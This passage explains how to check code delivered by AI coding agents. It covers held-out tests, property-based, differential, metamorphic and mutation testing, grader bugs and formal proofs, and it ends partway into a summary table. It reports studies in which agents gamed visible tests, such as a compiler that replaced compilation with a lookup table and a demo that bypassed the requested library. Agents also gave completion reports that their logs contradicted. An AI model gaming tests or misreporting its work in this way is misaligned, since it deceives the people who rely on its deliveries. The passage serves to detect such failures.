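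Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with names that mark them as tests, so they may have missed times when GPT-5.2 ran the projects' existing tests or tried out its code on the command line. The tasks were repairs to established projects, most of which already have plenty of tests, so self-written tests might help more in a new project. The tests in SWE-bench Verified also sometimes reject correct work. Even with these limits, the results show that a new test file delivered with code is weak evidence that the code is right.

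### Visible tests as a target

Tests can mislead even when all their expected answers are correct. Visible tests are those the agent can run or read while it works. The agent normally runs them and changes whatever fails until they all pass, so nearly every session it finishes ends with a pass, whether the code is good or bad. Held-out tests check the same specification, but the agent never sees them or their results, so it can't adjust its code to them.

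*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between coding agents' results on tests they could see and on held-out tests, which they could not. It set the agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might select records, another might join two tables and a third might group the results. The held-out tests combine these features, as real queries do, but add no requirement that the specification doesn't already contain.

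The gap is the percentage of visible tests a program passes minus the percentage of held-out tests it passes. A program that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 points.

Nearly all the agents finished with close to perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, though their visible scores were almost the same.

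Gaps also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The line rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose, though, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would mean that size explained all the variation and 0 that it explained none. The trend is a reason to be more careful with large deliveries, but it can't predict the gap for any particular one.

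The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code, looked up the fingerprint in the table and produced a program that printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

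Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

### Gaming or unfinished work

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. In one database, the code for grouping couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and they write that this was not deliberate. Their name for the measure, the "reward hacking gap", suggests that the agent exploited the tests, which is fair for the lookup table but not for this database.

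Unfinished work would produce a gap even if nobody had tried to game the tests, because a test that needs several features at once is harder to pass. Suppose each of four features works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features pass 90% of the time, but a test that needs all four passes only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, a gap of 24 points.

Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler under human supervision, and its developers never used the SpecBench tests. They used a different collection of more than 900 programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The developers' collection contained only valid programs, so it hadn't revealed this problem.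 The median gap for agents that worked alone on this task was 55 points. Gaming could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the supervised compiler was a much larger project.

Zhao and colleagues helped separate the explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If an agent could do the work but had been aiming at the wrong target, this should have closed the gap. The gap did mostly close for the SQL database, falling from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that on those tasks the agents couldn't get the features to work together even when the visible tests required it.

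Either explanation is a reason not to accept the work, because the program doesn't do what the specification requires. The difference matters when deciding what to do next, since an unfinished database can be worth finishing but a lookup table contains nothing to build on. A reader can often tell the two apart by searching the delivered code for names, phrases or values from the visible tests, which don't belong there.

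Longer runs don't reliably help. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed by itself, but the real goal was to train a whole model faster. The share of tasks with a better visible score but no gain in training speed rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

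### A working demo and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a failure that held-out tests of the same kind would also have missed. They asked agents to rebuild a data table with sortable columns and selectable rows as a library (a package of code) so that other programs could reuse it. The original was written for React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular.

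The researchers judged the result with 222 tests that click, drag and type in a browser. These tests can't click on a library, so they need a demo, a small web page that displays the table. The agents were supposed to build a demo that used their library.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times each in three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, but the instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped that caution and some other guidance. An agent that ran the tests saw their names and whether they passed, but not their code.

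They then examined the four parts of the library that have to keep track of state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A part counted as bypassed if the demo implemented the behaviour itself and the library's version was unused or didn't exist.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Runs with a bypassed part | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs with a bypassed part |
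|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Runs without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189. Runs with access scored almost perfectly, except for one GPT-5.5 run that never used its access and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs with access, at least part of the code that passed the tests was in the demo, not in the library that the researchers had requested. A perfect score didn't show which code had passed, because Claude scored 222 both with a sound library and with one that the demo largely ignored.

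The researchers confirmed this by replacing the code that did the work in one part of the library with code that does nothing, then rerunning that part's tests. If the tests depend on the library, some of them must now fail. Disabling the resizing code in one of Claude's libraries reduced the number of passing resize tests from 29 to 17. Disabling it in GPT-5.5's library left the number at 29, because the demo was using its own copy of the code. Disabling any of the 12 parts that existed but that the demo didn't use changed nothing.

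For almost any delivery, a reader can ask someone to break the new code on purpose and rerun the tests, which takes little effort. If every test still passes, the tests weren't testing that code.

Nothing in the work reports indicated the problem. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its report listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and 222 passing tests. In another run, the agent wrote in its notes that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". This looks more deliberate than accidental, although the researchers also take seriously the possibility that the agents didn't recognize that their reports differed from what they had built.

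In the six runs without access, the agents delivered real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong. The agents had checked their work with small tests of their own, which couldn't cover behaviour that depends on clicking and dragging. One agent, which missed 33 behaviours, considered trying the table in a browser but decided that its own tests were enough.

GPT-5.5 bypassed part of its library in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two of six. The difference may be real, but if both models were equally likely to do this, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. All 18 runs used the same task. The contrast between runs with and without access is also partly built in, because none of the six runs without access produced a demo, so those agents had nowhere else to put the behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that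 their results show that this failure happens, but not how common it is.

### Development scores and delivered agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 25 tasks and five models in its main comparison. In each task, a coding agent has to build or improve another agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions from a database. The coding agent starts from nothing in ten tasks, adds features to an existing product in another ten, and tries to raise a working agent's score in the other five.

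In each of the first 20 tasks, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two development cases, which it can use to test its work and get a score. The researchers then freeze the agent's code and run it on six held-out cases, which include requirements that the development cases don't cover.

In 11 of the 50 runs that started from scratch, the agent finished development with a score of at least 90 out of 100. The code it delivered in those 11 runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

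A database analyst built by the model Qwen3.6 recognized requests by phrases from the two development cases and answered with queries written for those cases. Its development score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On the held-out cases, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth looked for a table that didn't exist.

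As with SpecBench, the held-out cases can be harder, so unfinished work probably explains part of the difference. The five improvement tasks allow a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues drew the development and held-out cases from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. The researchers found that the agent had fitted its work to the visible cases in 14 runs. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for the kinds of office task it could see and chose among them by keyword. It gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

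Part of the 13.1 points was luck. Each run could submit several versions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest development score. In 19 of the 25 runs, the best version solved at most one more case than the second best. When scores vary by chance, the highest of five usually overstates how good that version is, even if all five are equally good.

Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' final reports with the records:

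| | Built from nothing | Improved a working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted nine of the 40 claims of completion (23%) and none of the 21 admissions. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required files for both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

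This rate is lower than the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found to contain an unfaithful claim, but Wang and colleagues used a narrower standard. They counted a report only if the record contradicted it, so failure on held-out cases didn't count against a report about development testing. An agent could accurately report that "both development cases pass" and still deliver work that scored 9.9.

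Some of the delivered agents also misreported their own results in use. This happened in 13 of the 33 runs that added features to an existing product and delivered something. One agent said that a change to a workspace had been applied exactly once, but the log showed that it had never been applied locally.

Some examples can still help an agent. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two of the tasks, with three runs for each number. The PDF translator's average held-out score was 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For an agent that makes slide presentations, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. The first two examples raised both scores a lot, probably because they showed the agent what a valid delivery looked like, but adding two more didn't raise either score further.

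Wang and colleagues also told the agent to write extra test cases and test its work on them. The translator's average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 and the presentation maker's from 29.6 to 31.2, both within normal variation between runs. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for test files.

Most pairs of model and task in the main comparison were run only once, and scores can vary a lot between runs. On one task, three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Another weakness is that a language model did the scoring for the first 20 tasks. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a drop from 90 to 9.9.

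### Trying until something passes

An agent that makes many attempts and keeps the first one that passes can produce misleading passes, even if it never fits its code to the tests.

Let p be the share of attempts that are right (not the failure rate, as in the previous section), and let f be the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests. Assume that right code always passes. Out of 1,000 attempts with p = 0.20 and f = 0.10, 200 are right and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 80 pass. So 280 attempts pass, and 200 of those, or 71%, are right. In general, the share of passing attempts that are right is

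p / (p + (1 − p)f).

On a harder task with p = 0.02, only 20 of the 1,000 attempts are right, and 98 of the 980 wrong ones pass. The tests are as good as before, but only 17% of the passing attempts are right.

Retrying doesn't improve that share. If the attempts are independent, the first one to pass is just as likely to be right on the thirtieth try as on the first. Retrying only makes it more likely that something will pass. For the harder task, the chances are:

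| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | The accepted code is right | The accepted code is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 28% | 12% | 59% |
| 30 | 2% | 17% | 81% |

With one attempt, the agent will most likely report failure, which is correct, but with 30 it will almost certainly report success and usually be wrong. Better tests help far more than extra attempts. If only 1% of wrong attempts passed the tests, 67% of passing attempts would be right.

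A pass after several failed attempts is also weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the failures suggest that the task is hard for the agent. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half of an agent's tasks (p = 0.50) and a 2% chance on the other half (p = 0.02), and a wrong attempt passes the tests 10% of the time on both (f = 0.10). The code is then correct for 78% of the tasks that pass on the first attempt, but for only 35% of those that first pass on the fifth, since most of the easy tasks have already passed by then.

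Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with real models. They generated at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted ones for correctness with the larger set of tests by Liu and colleagues. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

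Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a benefit to each right solution and a penalty to each wrong one. Even if the attempts themselves were free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because later attempts added more wrong solutions than right ones. When the penalty was larger than the benefit, the best number for a weak model could be zero. It is also zero for the harder task above, even if the benefit and penalty are equal, because a single attempt is five times as likely to lead to an accepted wrong solution as to an accepted right one.

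The models in that study are old, and people had written the tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the wrong answers of stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both results can hold because the two studies describe different quantities. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, which raises p, but subtler ones, which raises f. If p = 0.80 and f = 0.30, 93% of passing attempts are right, compared with 71% for the weaker model in the first example. A reader can therefore trust a pass from the stronger model more, even though the same tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

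Real attempts usually aren't independent, because an agent reads the failure messages before it tries again. If it uses them to understand the problem, p rises and later attempts are better than the formula predicts. But f rises instead if the agent uses them to pass the tests by any means, as with the lookup-table compiler, where f was close to 1.

### Who writes the tests and which files stay closed

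A test's expected values should come from the request, not from the code. If a person writes three or four cases by hand before the agent starts, including an awkward one such as splitting 100 cents among three people, the agent's misreading of the request can't affect the expected values. If the agent writes the tests, the person can still check these values without reading any code, for example by noticing that 33, 33 and 33 don't add up to 100. It also helps to ask the agent where each value came from, and to reject "the current output" as an answer unless the test is only meant to detect later changes.

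The agent should see some examples, since agents do much worse without any. Others should be held out, and hiding the test code isn't enough. In the data table experiment, the agents never saw that code, but they could run the tests as often as they liked, and one ran them 114 times. Wang and colleagues keep the held-out cases outside the agent's workspace, freeze the delivery before running them, and return feedback only on the development cases. A small team can do much the same by keeping the held-out cases in a folder that the agent has no permission to open.

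The held-out cases should combine features that the visible cases check separately, and should use the product in the form the person requested. For a library, they should use a new program that imports it, not the demo that came with it.

If an agent's code fails a held-out test and the person gives the agent the details, the test is no longer held out, because the agent can adjust its code to that test. The next decision about whether to accept the code needs a test that the agent hasn't been told about.

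The agent also shouldn't be able to change the files that determine whether it passes. These include the tests and their expected values, the settings that control which tests run, and the build scripts. One AgentSWE task, for example, forbids changes to the build configuration, the list of installed packages and the benchmark cases. Instructions alone may not be enough, so it is safer to run the final check on a clean copy with the original versions of those files restored. The agent can use its report to flag any test it considers wrong. It can put new tests in a separate folder so that nobody confuses them with the tests used for the final check.

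Finally, the person should find out how many attempts came before the pass. The transcript shows this for a single session, but if a system started several sessions and kept the best result, the number may appear only in that system's log.

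## Checks that reach inputs nobody listed

Held-out tests stop an agent from fitting its code to the expected answers, but they contain only the cases that somebody thought of. Other methods can reach further by generating inputs with a program or covering all inputs at once with a proof. Nobody can work out thousands of right answers by hand, so each method needs another way to recognize a wrong one.

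### Rules instead of expected answers

The bill splitter from the earlier sections charges three people 33 cents each for a bill of 100 cents and loses a cent. To catch this with an example, somebody has to think of a bill that doesn't divide evenly. In property-based testing, a person writes down properties, which are rules that must hold for every permitted input, and leaves the choice of inputs to a program. Two properties are enough to start with here:

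1. The shares add up to the total.
2. No two shares differ by more than one cent.

Neither property mentions a particular bill, so the test needs no expected answers.

The next step is to write a generator, a short piece of code that produces random permitted inputs. This one might pick a total between 0 and 100,000 cents and a party of 1 to 20 people. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then runs the function on inputs from the generator and checks both properties each time. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If every total and party size were equally likely, about 82% of inputs would expose the missing cents, so the library would probably find the fault on the first or second try.

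Suppose the first failure is a bill of 8,317 cents for six people. Each pays 1,386, which comes to 8,316. The library then shrinks the failure by trying smaller totals and smaller parties, keeping each case that still fails, until it reaches a bill of one cent for two people, who both pay nothing. That case makes it obvious that the function drops the remainder, while the original failure could have many explanations.

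The second property matters once someone repairs the function. A careless repair could charge the first person the whole remainder. The shares would then add up to the total, but if 20 people split 119 cents, the first person would pay 24 cents and the others 5 each.

This method misses faults that break none of the stated properties, and faults that appear only on inputs the generator doesn't produce. For example, the generator above never produces a party of more than 20, so the 3/n bound on the failure rate wouldn't cover larger parties. A fault that appears only for one exact combination of total and party size will probably go undetected in 100 draws.

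Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects and found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average ordinary test. Much of the difference is probably because one property-based test runs the code on many inputs. A suite of property-based tests wouldn't necessarily catch 50 times as many faults as a suite of ordinary tests. More inputs brought diminishing returns, with 76% of the detected faults found within the first 20 inputs.

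### How well agents write the properties

People find it hard to think of good properties and generators, so it is attractive to give the job to a coding agent. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do it in *PBT-Bench*, by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that each library's own tests missed and that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. The agents had to work out the properties from the documentation. When prompted to use Hypothesis and test at least five documented rules, they found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs on average.

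The wording of the request greatly affected how many bugs Claude Opus 4.8 found. It found 39.3% of them when asked only for a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one. That rose to about 81% when it was asked to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, even without advice on what kinds of properties to look for.

Jing and colleagues also looked at a sample of the bugs that agents missed with the detailed prompt. In 31% of these cases, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range didn't include those inputs. An agent testing the bill splitter would make the first mistake if it skipped every bill that leaves a remainder because, for example, 100 cents can't be split equally among three people. The test would then pass no matter how many bills it tried. Anyone reading such a test should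 therefore first check which inputs it leaves out.

In real software, nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so false alarms matter too. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, wrote and ran the tests, and decided whether each failure was a bug. It produced 984 bug reports. One described a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

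Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested the property that Easter is always a Sunday, and the function violated it in various years when using the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. Like the agent that worked for the archive with the Russian registers, this one had a reasonable rule but assumed the wrong calendar.

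Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried nearly the same prompt with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They reported 180 bugs, of which 156 were wrong results that a test looking only for crashes would have missed. In the job scheduler cronie, for example, a job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also appeared in the listing for midnight on Monday.

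The share of alarms that turned out to be real depended on how much checking had already happened:

| What people judged | Number judged | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the agent's finished tests (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Reports of failures that the agent considered bugs (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| The reports that a model scored highest (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 18 (86%) |
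| Reports that the researchers had first read and reproduced (Naziri and colleagues) | 112 | 109 (97%) |

The rows involve different models and programs, so the exact differences between them don't mean much. The last row also leaves out 68 reports that maintainers hadn't yet answered. Even so, someone who gets only a message that a property test failed should expect the test to be wrong at least as often as the code. When the test is wrong, it usually checks for behavior that the documentation doesn't guarantee.

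Maaz and colleagues estimate that each valid bug cost about $10 in model fees, not counting the time people spent sorting the valid reports from the rest. They considered only 32% of the 50 sampled reports both valid and worth sending to a maintainer.

Just naming a testing technique in the prompt seems to achieve little. In September 2026, a software engineer published a comparison in which Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a program for the compression format Zstandard. The agent worked on the task 160 times with each of 30 instructions, such as "use property-based testing". The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test. No instruction stood out, and the runs with no testing advice scored higher than most of the others.

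The logs suggest why. In 63 of the 160 runs where the agent was told to use QuickCheck, another property-based testing library, it checked only one property. Agents that had to test with random inputs mostly fed the program random bytes, which it immediately rejected as invalid data. The agent generated random data in the proper format in only ten of those 160 runs, and doing so exposed real bugs in five of them.

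This doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement that Opus 4.8 showed in *PBT-Bench*, because the prompt there also told the agent to cover the documentation. The experiments also measured different things. *PBT-Bench* counted bugs that agents exposed in existing libraries, while the other experiment checked whether an agent's own program ended up correct. Both results support telling the agent which rules to test and what realistic inputs look like.

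### Comparison with a second program

For some software, a full set of rules would be almost as complicated as the program. A second program that does the same job can serve as the test oracle instead. A generator feeds the same inputs to both, and a person investigates any difference in their outputs. For the bill splitter, the second program could give each person one cent in turn until none are left. It would split 100 cents into 34, 33 and 33, which doesn't match the original's 33, 33 and 33.

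This works especially well with an established program to compare against. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a testing library that an agent used to compare newer programs with the originals they imitate. The agent found 30 bugs in a rewrite of the GNU core utilities (standard commands for handling files and text), 17 in a rewrite of the command shell bash, and 14 in a rewrite of the version-control program git. Including bugs in two databases, it found 80 verified bugs in about eight hours, for $330 in model fees, or about $4 per bug.

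If no established program exists, a model can write the second one. TrickCatcher, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, looks in this way for bugs in programs that already pass their tests. It has three steps:

1. A model reads the specification and the program and repairs any bug it thinks it sees. Repeating this gives up to ten variants. TrickCatcher throws away those that fail the existing tests.
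2. The model writes a generator for the inputs. When the model wrote the inputs directly, 40% of them were invalid.
3. TrickCatcher runs the program and the variants on each input. If any variant gives a different answer, TrickCatcher reports a possible bug and takes the variant's answer as the right one. If several different answers disagree with the program, it takes the most common of these.

One program had to decide whether three numbers were 5, 5 and 7 in some order. It checked only whether they added up to 17, which was enough to pass its four tests. But this means it also accepts 5, 4 and 8. A variant that sorts the numbers and compares them with 5, 5 and 7 correctly rejects that input, so comparing the two programs' outputs exposes the bug.

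Liu and colleagues tried TrickCatcher on 517 programs that passed their tests but contained a bug. Models had written 151 of these, which had passed the original HumanEval tests and failed the larger set. These are the results with ten variants:

| Programs | Alarms that were real | Inputs that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 251 in C++, written by people | 69.6% | 29.4% |
| 115 in Python, written by people | 77.8% | 29.1% |
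| 151 in Python, written by models | 83.1% | 37.1% |

The last column leaves out inputs that caused a false alarm. The share of programs whose bug came to light may be higher than the column's figures, because each program got 100 inputs and one is enough to expose a bug. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. With the newer DeepSeek-V3, the figures in the last row rose to 90.4% and 44.0%. When the researchers just asked GPT-3.5 for a test that would expose the bug, fewer than 9% of its alarms were real.

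TrickCatcher also raises false alarms on correct programs, an average of five per program when it uses ten variants, because it trusts any variant that disagrees. The more usual method is to accept the answer most variants give, but that works only if most of them don't make the same mistake.

If two versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some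 parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that variants often repeated the original program's wrong answer. In one comparison on the C++ programs, the model wrote ten versions from the specification alone. With majority voting, 16% of the inputs exposed the bug, compared with 22% under TrickCatcher's rule.

The September 2026 comparison had a similar result. None of the 160 runs with an instruction to compare implementations produced two complete implementations. Where a smaller comparison might have caught a bug, the agent had usually made the same mistake in both versions.

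So agreement between two programs by the same model is weak evidence that they are right, but a disagreement is worth investigating. The second program doesn't have to be correct to help expose a bug. Between 15% and 23% of the variants that did so gave wrong answers on other inputs. A second program helps more if it solves the problem differently, as the version that deals out cents does, or comes from someone else, but comparing programs won't catch a misreading that both share.

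### Relations between two outputs

Metamorphic testing can be used when nobody knows the right answer and there is no second program to compare against, as long as it is clear how the answer should change when the input changes. It runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks the relation between the outputs.

Suppose a shop queries its database for the number of orders over $20. Nobody knows the right number, but every order is either over $20, not over $20 or missing an amount. The counts from three separate queries, one for each case, must therefore add up to the total number of orders. Keles reports 19 bugs found with this and similar checks in two databases, DuckDB and DataFusion.

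About a fifth of the tests that the agent wrote for Naziri and colleagues were metamorphic. Some checked that two equivalent ways of writing a weekly schedule for cronie made a job run at the same times. Others checked that, in software that runs language models for many users at once, one user's answer didn't depend on what other users had asked.

Whether this kind of check finds a bug depends on the relation chosen. When three people split a bill, adding three cents to it should raise each share by one cent. The faulty bill splitter satisfies this relation. For example, it charges 33 cents each for a bill of 100 cents and 34 cents each for a bill of 103. Adding one cent to the bill should also add one cent to the sum of the shares. The bill splitter violates this second relation, because the shares add up to 99 cents whether the bill is 99 cents or 100.

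Agents in the September 2026 comparison often picked relations like the first, which were reasonable but didn't involve the parts of the Zstandard format that agents most often got wrong. It helps to ask the agent, before it chooses a relation, where subtle mistakes are likely.

### Faults planted on purpose

These tests can all pass either because the code is right or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing distinguishes the two by deliberately adding faults. A tool starts with code that passes, makes one small change, such as turning a plus into a minus, and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The tool then restores the code and tries the next change.

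Take a correct version of the bill splitter, in which the first people on the list pay the extra cents. It splits 101 cents among three people into 34, 34 and 33. Here are five changes to it, with the results of the three original example bills, which all divide evenly, and of the two properties:

| Change | Shares of 101 cents | Three even bills | Shares add up | Within one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
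| Drop the remainder | 33, 33, 33 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Round every share up | 34, 34, 34 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Charge the whole remainder to the first person | 35, 33, 33 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Return a single share for the whole bill | 101 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Let the last people on the list pay the extra cents | 33, 34, 34 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tests missed the fourth change because neither property requires one share per person. A third property with that requirement would catch it. The fifth change isn't a fault unless the request specified who pays the extra cents. Someone therefore has to look at each change the tests missed before concluding that the tests are inadequate.

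In the data table experiment, Ma and colleagues used a crude form of this method when they disabled parts of a library to see whether any test would fail. A full mutation run can take a long time because the tests run once for every fault. With 1,000 faults and a test suite that takes two minutes, the run takes about 33 hours, so it makes sense to plant faults only in the code the agent changed.

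Even if the tests catch every planted fault, the program may lack a feature, because nobody can plant a fault in code that doesn't exist. The score is also a poor target for an agent. Keles had trouble with agents that improved a measure of the quality of generated inputs without making the inputs better at finding bugs. As with held-out tests, it is safer if the agent doesn't know which faults will be planted.

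An agent's claim to have done mutation testing needs checking against the log. In the September 2026 comparison, agents told to use mutation testing rarely did, and mostly ran normal tests.

### Testing the checker

Grading software can have bugs too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one involving τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database. τ-bench grades an attempt by comparing the agent's final database with the one a reference solution produces. To produce the reference version, it resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's version.

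This did no harm in τ-bench's own software, which uses the first result and doesn't check the database again. But Chen had written separate software that graded each attempt after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the check compared the reference solution with itself. An agent could pass the database check by ending the conversation without making any changes.

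Chen corrected the results by replaying 4,320 recorded attempts on clean databases. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agents' ranking also changed, because the error had raised some scores more than others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had narrowly led with 98.0%, dropped to third of four.

The audit used eight checks of the grading code, and Chen tested those by planting faults as well. Chen made 21 faulty versions of the code and tried each in three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the fault measurably changed the code's behavior, and the checks caught 54 of these. The three misses were all the same fault, missed once in each setting. The grading code hid its own errors, so the check for that situation recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Chen invented both the faults and the checks, so the checks might catch a smaller share of unknown faults.

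A team can use the simplest of these checks on any program that accepts or rejects an agent's work:

- Submit work that does nothing. The checker must reject it.
- Submit a solution that is known to be right. The checker must accept it.
- Submit an unusual solution that also meets the request, such as a bill splitter that lets the last people pay the extra cents. The checker must accept that too.
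- Run the checker twice on the same work. It must give the same verdict both times and leave the work unchanged.

### Proof over every input

A proof can cover every bill at once. Let T be the total in cents and n the number of people, and let q and r be the quotient and remainder of T divided by n, so that T = nq + r and r is less than n. In the correct version of the function, r people pay q + 1 cents and the other n − r people pay q. The shares then add up to

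r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = T.

No two shares differ by more than one cent, since every share is either q or q + 1.

In formal verification, a verifier such as Dafny checks an argument like this against the code. Someone first writes the specification in a precise language. The programmer or a model then writes the code and hints for the verifier, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. If the verifier rejects the proof, the code may be wrong, or the hints may be inadequate.

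An accepted proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which can be almost empty, as in the study by Vempaty and colleagues, or just incomplete. Given only the two properties from the start of this section, a verifier would accept a function that returns the whole bill as a single share.

Proofs also depend on assumptions. The proof above assumes at least one person, so it gives no guarantee if a web page sends the function a party of zero. It also assumes numbers can grow without limit, which isn't true in most computer arithmetic.

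This second assumption caused a famous bug in binary search, a method that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* included a hand-written proof that its version was correct. Joshua Bloch reported in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) that both this version and his own, in Java's standard library, could fail on lists of more than about a billion entries. The code found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum, but in a 32-bit integer, a sum above 2,147,483,647 turns into a negative number.

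Parts of the program may have no proof. Verification languages let an author make the verifier accept a statement without proof, for example by writing "assume" in Dafny or "sorry" in Lean. A reader can search the code for these words. The proof also doesn't cover the code around the verified part, such as code that converts "$10.00" into cents before the bill splitter gets it.

Verified software is still worth testing. Keles lists two confirmed bugs in Cedar, a verified program that decides whether a user may perform an action, and two in QED, which proves that two database queries always give the same result. When a product is described as verified, it makes sense to ask which parts have proofs and what the proofs establish.

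Models can already produce proofs that a verifier accepts, but the proofs often establish little. In the September 2026 comparison, agents told to use Verus, a verifier for Rust, proved separate facts about arithmetic, such as that a position stays within its limits, and nothing about the program they had written. One proof assumed that three numbers were within a certain range and then concluded the same thing.

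The agents did somewhat better with Kani, another tool for Rust, which they sometimes ran on the program itself. In one of 160 runs, this caught a serious bug. None of the formal tools clearly improved the finished programs.

A person who accepts a proof from an agent can rely on the verifier to check the proof's steps. They still have to read the list of assumptions, and read the specification to see whether it describes what they asked for.

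### Where each method pays

For most everyday code, a few properties are the best place to start, because they take little time to write and need no second program. The other methods suit more particular situations:

| Method | What it needs | Where it pays | What it can miss |
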